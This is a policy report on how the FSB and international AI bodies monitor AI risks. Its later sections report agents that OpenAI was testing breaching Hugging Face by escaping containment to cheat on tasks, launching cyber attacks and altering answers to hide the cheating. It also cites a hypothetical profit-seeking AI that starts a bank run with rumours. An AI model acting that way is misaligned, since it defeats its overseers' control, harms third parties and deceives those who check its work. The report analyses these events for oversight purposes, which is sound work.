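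The FSB returned to the subject on 14 November 2024 with *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. By then, generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, had made AI much easier to use. The FSB singled out four vulnerabilities, all of which its 2017 report had at least touched on.

| | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on few suppliers | A few technology companies might become vital to finance while staying outside financial regulation | Markets for AI chips and cloud computing are already highly concentrated, and most firms can't afford to train their own language models |
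| Similar models acting alike | Shared data and strategies could make many firms react as one | Firms that adapt the same ready-made models may make similar trading, lending and pricing decisions |
| Cyber risk | A brief mention, as something to check | AI could make attacks more frequent and more damaging |
| Poor model governance | Models are hard to interpret, and many have learned only from calm markets | Models can also give confident false answers, and their training data are often secret |
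| Main requests | Keep monitoring and update the assessment | Fill data gaps, check whether existing rules are adequate and improve supervisors' skills |

Cyber risk changed the most. In 2024 the FSB cited research in which language models carried out successful cyber attacks without human help. The FSB expected criminals to benefit more than banks in the short run, because banks adopt new tools more cautiously.

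The FSB also described dangers that most bank supervisors would have found far-fetched in 2017. For example, an AI system told to maximise profit might bet against a bank's shares and then spread rumours to start a run on the bank. That scenario was hypothetical, but in May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, appeared to briefly move American share prices.

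The FSB's requests had changed less than its diagnosis. In 2017 it lacked data on who used AI, and in 2024 it reported that the national figures were mostly "irregular snapshots" of a narrow group of firms. In the FSB's defence, financial firms still appeared to make little use of generative AI for critical work in 2024, and detailed reporting would have been expensive. But asking a few standard survey questions from 2017 onwards would have cost little and given regulators a baseline from before ChatGPT, which they can no longer collect.

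### What regulators could measure

In 2025 South Africa's G20 presidency asked the FSB how financial authorities could monitor AI. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, published on 10 October 2025, draws on a survey of FSB members that received 28 responses. A large majority of respondents collected some data on AI adoption, mostly through questionnaires to firms. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

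They also had no common definition of AI. Some used the OECD's definition or the one in European Union law, others had their own, and a few had none. A country with a broad definition will report more AI than one with a narrow definition, even if their banks use identical software. Firms also disagreed about how to classify a model that a bank had bought and then adapted. Some called it "third-party" and others "internally developed", which makes it hard to tell how much the industry depends on outside suppliers.

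The FSB listed direct and proxy indicators that authorities could use. A direct indicator measures what an authority wants to track, such as the share of banks that use AI to approve loans. A proxy measures something easier to observe that may change with it, such as the number of job advertisements for AI specialists or mentions of AI in calls with investors.

Proxies are often cheaper and more up to date, but they can mislead. The US Census Bureau publishes survey results on firms' use of AI every two weeks, though its coverage is uneven for the largest financial institutions, whose failure would do the most damage. Patent data miss the models that banks rent from technology companies, because renting a model gives a bank nothing to patent. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, and AI's share of all their applications levelled off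 in the last three. An official who looked only at patents might have concluded that the banks' interest in AI had peaked just as generative AI was spreading.

The FSB found that no direct indicator was available for the danger of similar models acting alike. It suggested counting how many firms use each popular model, and it pointed to a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with differences in stock trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. The outages probably had little to do with the stock market, so the differences suggest that some investors were relying on ChatGPT, though they don't show that those investors were all trading in the same direction. Eight years after the FSB described this danger, it still had little evidence that AI-driven correlations affected markets, and no good way to look for them.

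The FSB had even less to offer on misaligned AI systems, meaning those that behave in ways their developers or users did not intend. It suggested tracking the share of a firm's critical AI systems that are not set up to stay within legal and ethical limits. A firm that knew it had such a system would presumably fix it or switch it off, so the reported share would probably be close to zero whatever the real danger.

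### Calculating one indicator

Supplier concentration is easier to measure. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ask British financial firms about their top three providers of AI models. A supervisor can turn the answers into a single figure:

**top-three share = mentions of the three most-named providers ÷ mentions of all providers × 100**

Suppose 50 firms name their providers, making 120 mentions in total, and the three providers named most often receive 25, 16 and 12. The top-three share is 53 ÷ 120, or about 44%. The real British figure for 2024 was also 44%, up from 18% in 2022.

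A supervisor would first check that similar firms had answered the same question in both years. If they had, a rise of 26 percentage points in two years would suggest that firms were independently choosing the same suppliers. The supervisor should then ask what would happen if one of those suppliers went offline for a day.

The answer depends on what the firms use the models for, but the top-three share counts a model that drafts emails the same as one that approves payments. In the same survey, outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, and firms rated about 16% of those as highly material to their business, so about 5% of all AI uses were both externally implemented and highly material. Concentration was therefore rising quickly in a technology that firms could mostly still do without. That is fairly reassuring, although the firms were judging the importance of their own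 systems, and even one badly chosen use could stop a bank from making payments.

A more useful version would count only critical uses. If 20 of the 120 mentions concerned critical services and one provider accounted for 12, its share would be 60%. A supervisor should worry more about the 60% than the 44%, especially if the firms would need months to switch providers.

### The supply chain behind an AI tool

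In a case study of generative AI, the FSB explained that even a careful count of suppliers can miss some of the dependence. It divided the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, ready-made models, and the applications people use.

A small insurer might buy a tool for handling claims from a software company. The software company rents a language model from an AI developer, the developer rents servers from a cloud provider, and the servers use chips from one manufacturer. The insurer depends on all four companies but has a contract with only the software company, so if its regulator asks who supplies its AI, that is probably the only one it will name. A hundred insurers could name a hundred different software companies and all lose service when the same cloud provider fails.

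The FSB considered chips the most concentrated layer. It also noted that some large technology companies sell cloud computing, models and chips together, so a bank that changes its model may still depend on the same company. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce this problem. The FSB cited R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A bank that runs such a model on its own machines can keep using it if the developer closes, though it still needs chips. Concentration also has some advantages, since a large cloud provider may have better security than a small bank could afford.

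The FSB recommended judging whether dependence on a supplier threatens the whole financial system by looking at how critical the service is, how few companies provide it, how easily firms could replace it, and how many important institutions would lose it at once. None of these factors is necessarily dangerous alone. Authorities had made the most progress in counting firms' relationships with suppliers, but the FSB found little evidence that they had studied in depth how easily firms could switch.

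Their surveys generally left out the AI suppliers themselves, many of which financial regulators do not supervise. The FSB suggested that authorities talk to AI companies where appropriate. In its press release, the FSB (2025) promised to help countries align their definitions and indicators, but described monitoring as "still at an early stage". Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) put the same point in its headline.

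### Mythos

In April 2026 the FSB began gathering information from its members about Mythos, a model developed by the American company Anthropic, according to Claims Journal. Officials wanted to judge whether such models would make autonomous cyber attacks more likely. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and chair of the FSB's vulnerabilities committee, said AI was enabling people to find and exploit weaknesses in software faster. He added, "There is no immediate cyber attack, there is no immediate crisis."

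The FSB had warned about this in general terms 17 months earlier, in its 2024 report, but its indicators were poorly suited to detecting the danger in advance. The cyber indicators it proposed in October 2025 were mostly counts of attacks and other incidents, which rise only after something has gone wrong. Officials were worried about what Mythos might enable, so tests of what new models can do would have been more useful as an early warning, but the FSB's list of cyber indicators included none.

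The FSB's members usually know more than outsiders, but this time a private company presumably held much of the relevant knowledge. Claims Journal reported concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Macklem promised that the FSB would share what it could "so that everybody is working with the right information". Such sharing helps a central bank that can't test the model itself, but the FSB could share only what its members had learned.

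When the Plenary met in London on 1 June, members worried about the repairs as well as the attacks. The FSB warned that fixing software flaws was important but could cause further problems if rushed. A bank that learns of a flaw in its payment software can install a repair that night, with little testing, or spend two weeks testing while attackers look for the same flaw. If hundreds of banks install the same faulty repair on the same night, they may all stop making payments at once, much like the "single node" of 2017.

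Bailey raised the issue in his August letter to G20 finance ministers. In its press release on the letter, the FSB (2026) called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bailey (2026) warned that these models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks and undermine confidence across the financial system. The economics matter because small banks may be safe today partly because attacking them isn't worth an expert's time, and they would lose that protection if AI made attacks cheap.

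In the letter, the FSB asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack and that their main technology suppliers were resilient. It also asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of AI models, a request that goes well beyond the usual work of finance ministers and central bankers. The FSB added that it was considering what it could do itself "within its mandate and expertise". That mandate is financial stability, so it covers AI only where AI affects finance. The FSB can warn that a model might help criminals attack banks, but warning that the same model might help them attack hospitals is outside its mandate.

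### The 12 sound practices

The FSB's main publication on AI in 2026 instead described how financial institutions could adopt AI responsibly, as the United States had requested as G20 president. The FSB published it on 10 June as a consultation draft of 12 "sound practices". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four cover the governance of AI across the organisation, including the role of the board and senior managers in deciding whether and how to use it. The other eight cover managing AI systems from development to everyday use.

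In its slides for a public event on 7 July, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB described the practices as "not intended to establish an international standard". According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB also said that it had not developed them to address risks from frontier models, but that some of them would help firms respond to such risks.

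This left a gap between what the FSB was most worried about and what it was advising firms to do. The practices help a bank adopt AI safely, but a criminal with a powerful model can attack a bank that uses no AI. Timing may explain much of the gap. The Plenary already had a report to review on 1 June, so drafting had probably begun before officials understood what Mythos could do. Ho Hern Shin, the Singaporean regulator who led the work, did mention frontier models when the draft came out. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* quotes her as saying they showed how quickly the technology was developing.

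The decision not to write a standard has at least two plausible explanations. The US government would probably have resisted new rules, as it may have done with private credit. Regulators in several countries had also told the FSB in 2025 that they preferred rules that apply to any technology, and planned to rely on existing ones unless AI-specific rules became necessary. Detailed rules for AI could also go out of date within a year.

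The consultation ran until 22 July. The FSB asked, among other things, whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI and whether its definitions were clear (FSB, 2026). The American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, the AI Standards Lab and many others responded (FSB, 2026). The FSB finalised the practices in October, according to its *Press Releases* page. Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers on 12 October, before their meeting in Bangkok, and the FSB's summary of his letter mentions the finished practices.

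Adoption of the sound practices will be hard to track. The FSB can count the governments that adopt a recommendation, but these practices are mainly for the boards and managers of thousands of firms, none of which has promised to follow them or report on them. National supervisors could ask firms about the practices during inspections, but are not required to.

### AI as an investment

The FSB's reports of 2017, 2024 and 2025 dealt mostly with AI as a tool that financial firms or criminals might use. In November 2026 the Plenary turned to AI as something that people borrow money to build. The Japanese news article on the meeting gave as its headline the FSB's concern about the rapid growth of debt behind AI investment, and said AI and stablecoins would be priorities for 2027. (Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar.)

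In 2017 the FSB listed investment in AI among the technology's benefits because it could stimulate economic growth. It can still do that, but the way it is financed may create a vulnerability. If AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres and then earn less than expected, their lenders will lose money, however well those lenders govern their own use of AI. Private credit funds would be among those lenders, since they already do many deals with AI-related companies. Bailey added in his August letter that investors were borrowing more to buy shares while optimism about AI was keeping prices high, which could make a fall in the market worse.

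The indicators from October 2025 measure how much financial firms use AI, not how much they lend to the companies that build it, so they would not reveal this danger. To detect it, the FSB will need its work on private credit and share prices, including private credit data that its members have struggled to collect.

### What followed the warnings

AI moved up the agenda of the FSB and the G20. In 2017 it was a subject for the FSB's innovation specialists. By 2026, two G20 presidencies in a row had asked for reports on it, and the FSB's chair was writing to finance ministers about it. The FSB wasn't solely responsible for this change, since hardly any government could have ignored AI after ChatGPT was released. The requests for reports show only that ministers wanted advice.

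Much of the national action came before the FSB's requests. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set up a forum on AI in 2020 and ran a survey in 2022. American banking regulators asked for public comment on AI in 2021. The European Union reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, almost a year before the FSB asked members to check whether their rules were adequate. In these cases, national and EU authorities probably influenced the FSB more than it influenced them. The FSB used British surveys as its main example of how to measure dependence on suppliers.

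It is harder to tell whether the work that came after November 2024 was a response to the FSB's report. IOSCO published a report on AI in capital markets in March 2025, the Bank of England published one on AI and financial stability in April, and the international association of insurance supervisors issued a paper on supervising AI in July. Italian regulators had the OECD survey every type of financial firm they supervise. All of this fits what the FSB had asked for. But these institutions belong to the FSB or work closely with its members, and the March and April reports came out so soon that work on them may have started before the FSB's report appeared. Most authorities in the FSB's survey said they planned to collect more data on AI, which they might have done anyway.

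So far, the evidence of how the practices affect firms is mostly a prediction. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors in several countries. It advises financial institutions to compare their policies with the practices, keep a central inventory of their AI systems and manage suppliers more carefully. Skadden sells such advice, and it was writing about the draft practices. Still, if many banks follow recommendations like these, the practices could affect firms' behaviour before any regulator mentions them.

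By early December 2026 the final practices were less than two months old. Better evidence would be an inspection manual that cites them, or a bank that gives them as its reason for changing a policy. Simply comparing banks' policies before and after October 2026 would not be enough, because banks that had heard about Mythos had good reason to review their defences that year regardless of the FSB's work.

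## International bodies that already monitor AI risks

The FSB can warn about AI only where it affects finance. By the end of 2026, the main international efforts to monitor AI more broadly were a scientific report requested by governments, a United Nations panel of experts, an OECD database of incidents, and a network of government institutes that study how to test AI models. None of them can compel a developer or a government to act. Most of their work is scientific assessment or record-keeping, although some also serves as early warning.

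### How each body works

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. After an interim version, the first full edition appeared in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The second came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

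More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). An official could therefore object to a passage but not veto it, whereas an FSB member might be able to. The report summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*).

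The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets three-year terms for 40 experts, who are to synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. They can add thematic briefs when they see a need. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The mandate excludes military AI. Bengio chairs this body too, with Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

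The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Panel (2026) describes the report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. It presents its reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days, and the Panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly twice a year. The Dialogue is for discussion, and its main product is a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs.

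Since 2023, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has tracked events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could have caused it (hazards). According to its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD has also developed a common framework for reporting incidents so that countries can compare their records. Under a separate OECD framework, developers have been able since February 2025 to answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risks. The questionnaire is based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary, and the answers are self-reported.

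The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, dates from November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026). China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name omits "safety", as the trade publication MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The members now concentrate on how to test models well, which is useful to anyone who wants to issue warnings but is different from issuing them.

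| | Who does the work | Information used | Frequency | Main audience | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 independent experts | Existing scientific evidence | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Governments at AI summits | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Existing research | Annual report, plus briefs | General Assembly and Global Dialogue | No |
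| OECD incident monitor | Software that sorts news reports | News articles | Continuous | Policymakers and researchers | No |
| Network of institutes | Institutes from ten members | Members' testing experience and exchanges with industry | Periodic meetings | The members themselves | Only on how to test models |

### From a disputed danger to a real breach

A recurring concern in these publications is that people might lose control of AI agents, systems that can plan and act on their own using tools such as a web browser. In 2026 this danger became hard to separate from the danger of AI-assisted cyber attacks.

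The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report said that expert opinion on loss of control varied "greatly", according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a news summary. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought its likelihood was modest but that it deserved attention because it would be so severe. Bengio told the Guardian that agents were still in development and could not yet plan far enough ahead to eliminate jobs wholesale. A minister could have learned from these statements that experts disagreed, but not how soon to prepare.

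The second edition was firmer, concluding that existing safety practices could not keep up with AI's capabilities (heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*). It also named cyber misuse among the growing risks (CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). On 20 February, at a session about the report, Bengio went further and singled out agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, which leaves people with less oversight (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)).

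Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026)). Bengio later said that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyber attacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. His February description fits these events well, but he gave no date or probability, and a report that covers many risks is likely to include one that fits whatever happens next.

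If the breach began in May, it came 10 to 14 weeks after Bengio's remarks. That is enough time for a company to secure a test environment, but few governments could write a rule that quickly. The first edition had described the general danger more than a year earlier, when governments still had time to legislate but there was much less agreement that they needed to.

The UN panel published its preliminary report during the breach or just after it ended. The panel said there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions and that evidence of violations was accumulating, but the example in its summary came from laboratories. Because the panel synthesises existing research, it cannot describe an incident until somebody discloses it.

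The American government had already intervened by then, for a different reason. In April, Anthropic's Mythos had shown how good AI was becoming at finding software flaws. The Panel reports that the best models could reproduce 83.1% of the known software flaws in one standard test, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The government told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, then asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the restrictions on Anthropic to national security concerns. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

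Officials acted within about five months of the report's second edition, but the capabilities of one new model, Mythos, probably influenced them more than the report did. The two editions may have helped officials understand the implications of Mythos more quickly. Internal memos from before April could show whether the editions had this effect.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. It names three conditions for this, all present in the breach: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel did not predict a severe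 loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This warning about future systems is useful, although it came about two months after the breach.

### Counting incidents from the news

The OECD's monitor could in principle detect a new kind of harm faster than an annual report. It gets its data from Event Registry, a service that groups news articles about the same event, so fifty articles about one deepfake should count as one incident. An AI system then categorises the events by country, sector, severity and type of harm. The OECD's descriptions of the monitor's scale differ. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives over 150,000 articles a day, while another OECD page refers to 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day.

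News reports appear quickly, and the OECD can read them without anyone's permission. WHO also scans the news for outbreaks, but it can then ask the government concerned to verify a report, whereas the OECD cannot oblige a company to confirm that its model caused an accident.

Some harms never reach the news. A company may fix a dangerous fault quietly, and a person whose loan application a faulty model rejected may never learn why. The monitor relies on what the OECD calls reputable international outlets, so it is also likely to miss harms that only a local newspaper covered. A simple way to think about the resulting count is:

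**recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that reach the news × share the software recognises**

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in a year, 5% of them reach the news, and the software recognises 80% of those. The monitor records 40. The next year there are again 1,000 incidents, but editors have become more interested in AI and cover 10% of them, so the monitor records 80. The count has doubled although the number of incidents has not changed. The count can also fall without any drop in incidents if journalists get bored with a common problem and stop reporting it.

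Even when an incident count rises because of real harm, the risk per use may have fallen. The UN panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. If incidents double while use triples, AI is doing more harm in total, but each use is safer on average. A health ministry might care mainly about the total, and an engineer about the rate per use.

The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids these problems by sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share of the coverage has changed. If general interest in AI doubles the coverage of every theme, the raw counts double but the shares stay the same. Shares can also mislead, however. If health incidents increase from 20 to 30 while the total grows from 100 to 300, health's share falls from 20% to 10% even though more patients were harmed.

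A better check would compare the monitor with a source that does not depend on journalists, such as compulsory reports from developers or hospital records. If the monitor included 60% of the serious events in those records one year and 90% the next, much of any increase in its count would reflect better coverage. Until someone makes this comparison, the monitor is more useful for finding examples of a harm than for measuring how common it is.

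It is also poorly suited to tail risks. The Hugging Face breach would appear as one event among thousands, and only after a newspaper reported it. The OECD's category of hazards helps a little, because it includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

### What governments did with the reports

These bodies have most clearly influenced who discusses AI risks and where. At the launch of the Panel's preliminary report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "Do not wait" and said they could no longer claim they did not know (United Nations (2026)). The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but Guterres can use its findings to demand action.

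On 23 September, two days after the thematic brief, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. He told its members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had "no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Few scientists have addressed a more powerful body, since the Council can impose binding obligations on states. His speech was much more forceful than the Panel's text, and a government that dislikes his opinions may struggle to separate them from the Panel's findings.

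The Panel had less visible influence on the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The Panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page). CADE picks out different recurring themes from the co-chairs' summary: gaps between rich and poor countries, infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation.

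Timing partly explains this. The organisers had spent six months on consultations, received more than 1,500 written submissions, and announced the programme by 15 June (United Nations (2026)). Delegates then had five days to read the Panel's report. Safe and secure AI was one of the programme's four themes, but the report came too late to shape the agenda.

Priorities also differed. Most UN members do not develop frontier models and are more immediately worried about being left without access to AI or any say in how it works. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel in February, China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The Panel's preliminary report discusses the subject at length.

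The network of institutes has influenced testing methods, but its members may influence the network more than it influences them. After the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said the preliminary consensus reflected many of its own ongoing efforts, including a draft guide to automated tests (NIST, 2026). The FSB also drew on a member country's work when it used British surveys as its model for measuring dependence on AI suppliers.

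### Speed and scrutiny

Critics often complain that scientific assessments are slow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years to produce its reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bodies that assess AI work much faster, but their subject also changes faster. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow about three- to eightfold in the 12 months between annual reports.

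The Panel responds by updating its work during the year and publishing briefs on urgent subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel released the Hugging Face brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York. That was probably the right choice for an early warning, since a thoroughly reviewed account in 2027 would have reached far fewer ministers. However, it leaves the Panel more vulnerable when critics find faults.

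Criticism of the brief came within about two weeks. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that it treated a company's failure of security and oversight as a mystery inside the model. They object to language that suggests agents have motives, and they wanted more attention to legal liability. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a related complaint about the preliminary report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

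The Panel had anticipated some of this. The brief states that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from companies' choices about training and deployment. It also discusses liability, and the press release says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Tucker and colleagues quote the disclaimer but think the rest of the brief does not adhere to it.

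The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on the cause. Existing liability law may be enough if the problem is careless companies. But if training gives agents goals that nobody intended, even a careful company could have the same problem, and governments would need a way to check the models themselves. Both explanations could be true of this breach. The critics are right that even a panel that recommends nothing can influence governments through the cases it chooses. But they do not explain why better security at one company would make the next, more capable agent safe.

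### Public evidence and private knowledge

These bodies rely on published research, which limits what they can know about the newest models. Developers have internal test results that a scientific panel has no right to see. The UN panel admits in its report that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI "remain embryonic", and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The FSB has a similar problem with AI companies, but in finance it can ask supervisors to collect data from banks.

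Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They may understand frontier models better than most of their colleagues, but they have a reason to be careful about what they say about their employers. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms. These disclosures help readers see where to be suspicious, but they cannot make a company release test results it wants to keep private.

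Government institutes may be better placed to get such information, because a company may trust them with a model before its release. But they have mainly used the network to agree on methods, which does not mean they would share warnings. If the British institute found something alarming in an American company's model, it might have promised the company not to tell the other nine members.

Independence from governments can also make a body's warnings easier for them to ignore. During the negotiations over the Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The richer countries largely got their way, and the Panel's findings need no UN approval. The Panel can therefore use blunter language than the FSB's Plenary would normally accept. But a finance or technology minister can treat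 its report as somebody else's opinion, whereas FSB members may feel obliged to act on warnings they have approved.

### Overlap and uneven support

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel publish similar warnings within months of each other, but Bengio leads or co-leads both, so their agreement does not amount to two fully independent opinions. The Report concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, while the panel also covers AI's benefits and its effects on development, human rights and culture. There is a case for having both, since the Report can go deeper and the panel addresses every UN member.

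UN agencies also compete with one another for mandates and shrinking donations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which says governments did not want to entrust the Panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now helps coordinate the secretariat, alongside staff from other agencies. The Panel replies that the secretariat only provides support and does not direct the scientific work.

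The largest problem is American opposition. The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel without a vote in August 2025, but by February 2026 the United States was demanding a recorded vote on the members. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The American representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". The Inquirer reported that another American official objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

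Guterres said the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The fear of losing authority to the Panel is harder to square with its mandate, which doesn't even allow it to recommend policies. The worry about political influence has more substance. Ukraine supports the Panel but abstained because it believed that the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

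The American position matters more than one vote in 121 would suggest. The Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and that China has 15%. The American and Chinese governments are therefore the most important audience for a warning about frontier models. Two American and two Chinese scientists sit on the Panel, which gives it some expertise from both countries, but their membership does not commit either government to anything.

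The United States opposes the UN process but has stayed in the network of institutes, where it says it will "advocate for U.S. interests". It may find technical cooperation among ten members easier to accept than a process that includes almost every country. China supports the UN process but is not in the network.

The Panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during the session that opens that September. By then, the Panel will have had only two annual cycles to win over its critics.

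## Would an FSB-style body work for advanced AI?

Many of the FSB's members can act at home on the warnings they hear, unlike the UN panel's experts and most of the AI institutes. Several people have proposed an AI equivalent of the FSB, but they disagree about who should belong to it and whether it should be able to compel anyone.

### The proposals

The best-known plan appears in a 2023 article by Ian Bremmer, a political analyst, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the AI company Inflection. *The AI Power Paradox* called for a scientific panel, an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. The board would pool the expertise of national regulators, deal directly with technology companies, and try to prevent or contain AI-related crises.

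Bremmer and Suleyman would also give the board a power that the FSB lacks. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Governments would find a board with this enforcement power much harder to accept than a copy of the FSB. A takedown might also come too late. Bremmer and Suleyman mention that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked within days of its debut. No authority can recall every copy of a leaked file. They also want states to keep a final veto over policy, but don't explain what happens when a government refuses an order.

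In December 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman added in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article for the IMF's magazine, that governments should make AI companies parties to international agreements. The FSB, by contrast, has no commercial banks as members. AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, but as parties they could also help weaken the rules they would have to follow.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed in October 2023, considered both scientific and financial models. Its interim report that December raised the idea of a "techno-prudential" approach, similar to how central bankers protect the financial system. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was more cautious. Its seven recommendations included a global fund, an AI office within the UN, and the scientific panel and policy dialogue that now exist. None was a stability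 board, although Bremmer was a rapporteur for the group, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. The group thought governments might later need an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks grew.

Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A commission would build expert consensus on risks. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance. Countries might join it to gain access to AI technology. A third body would spread the benefits of AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. An FSB-style body would combine the commission's work with much of the governance organisation's.

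In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. He hoped it would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

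| | FSB | Geotechnology Stability Board | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies | Technical officials, with support from national regulators | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
| Tasks | Find vulnerabilities, coordinate policy, monitor implementation | Prevent and respond to AI-related crises | Design tests, and examine frontier models up to 30 days before release |
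| Powers | None over members | Take down dangerous models or direct national authorities to do so | None at first, but later a model would have to pass to enter the US market |
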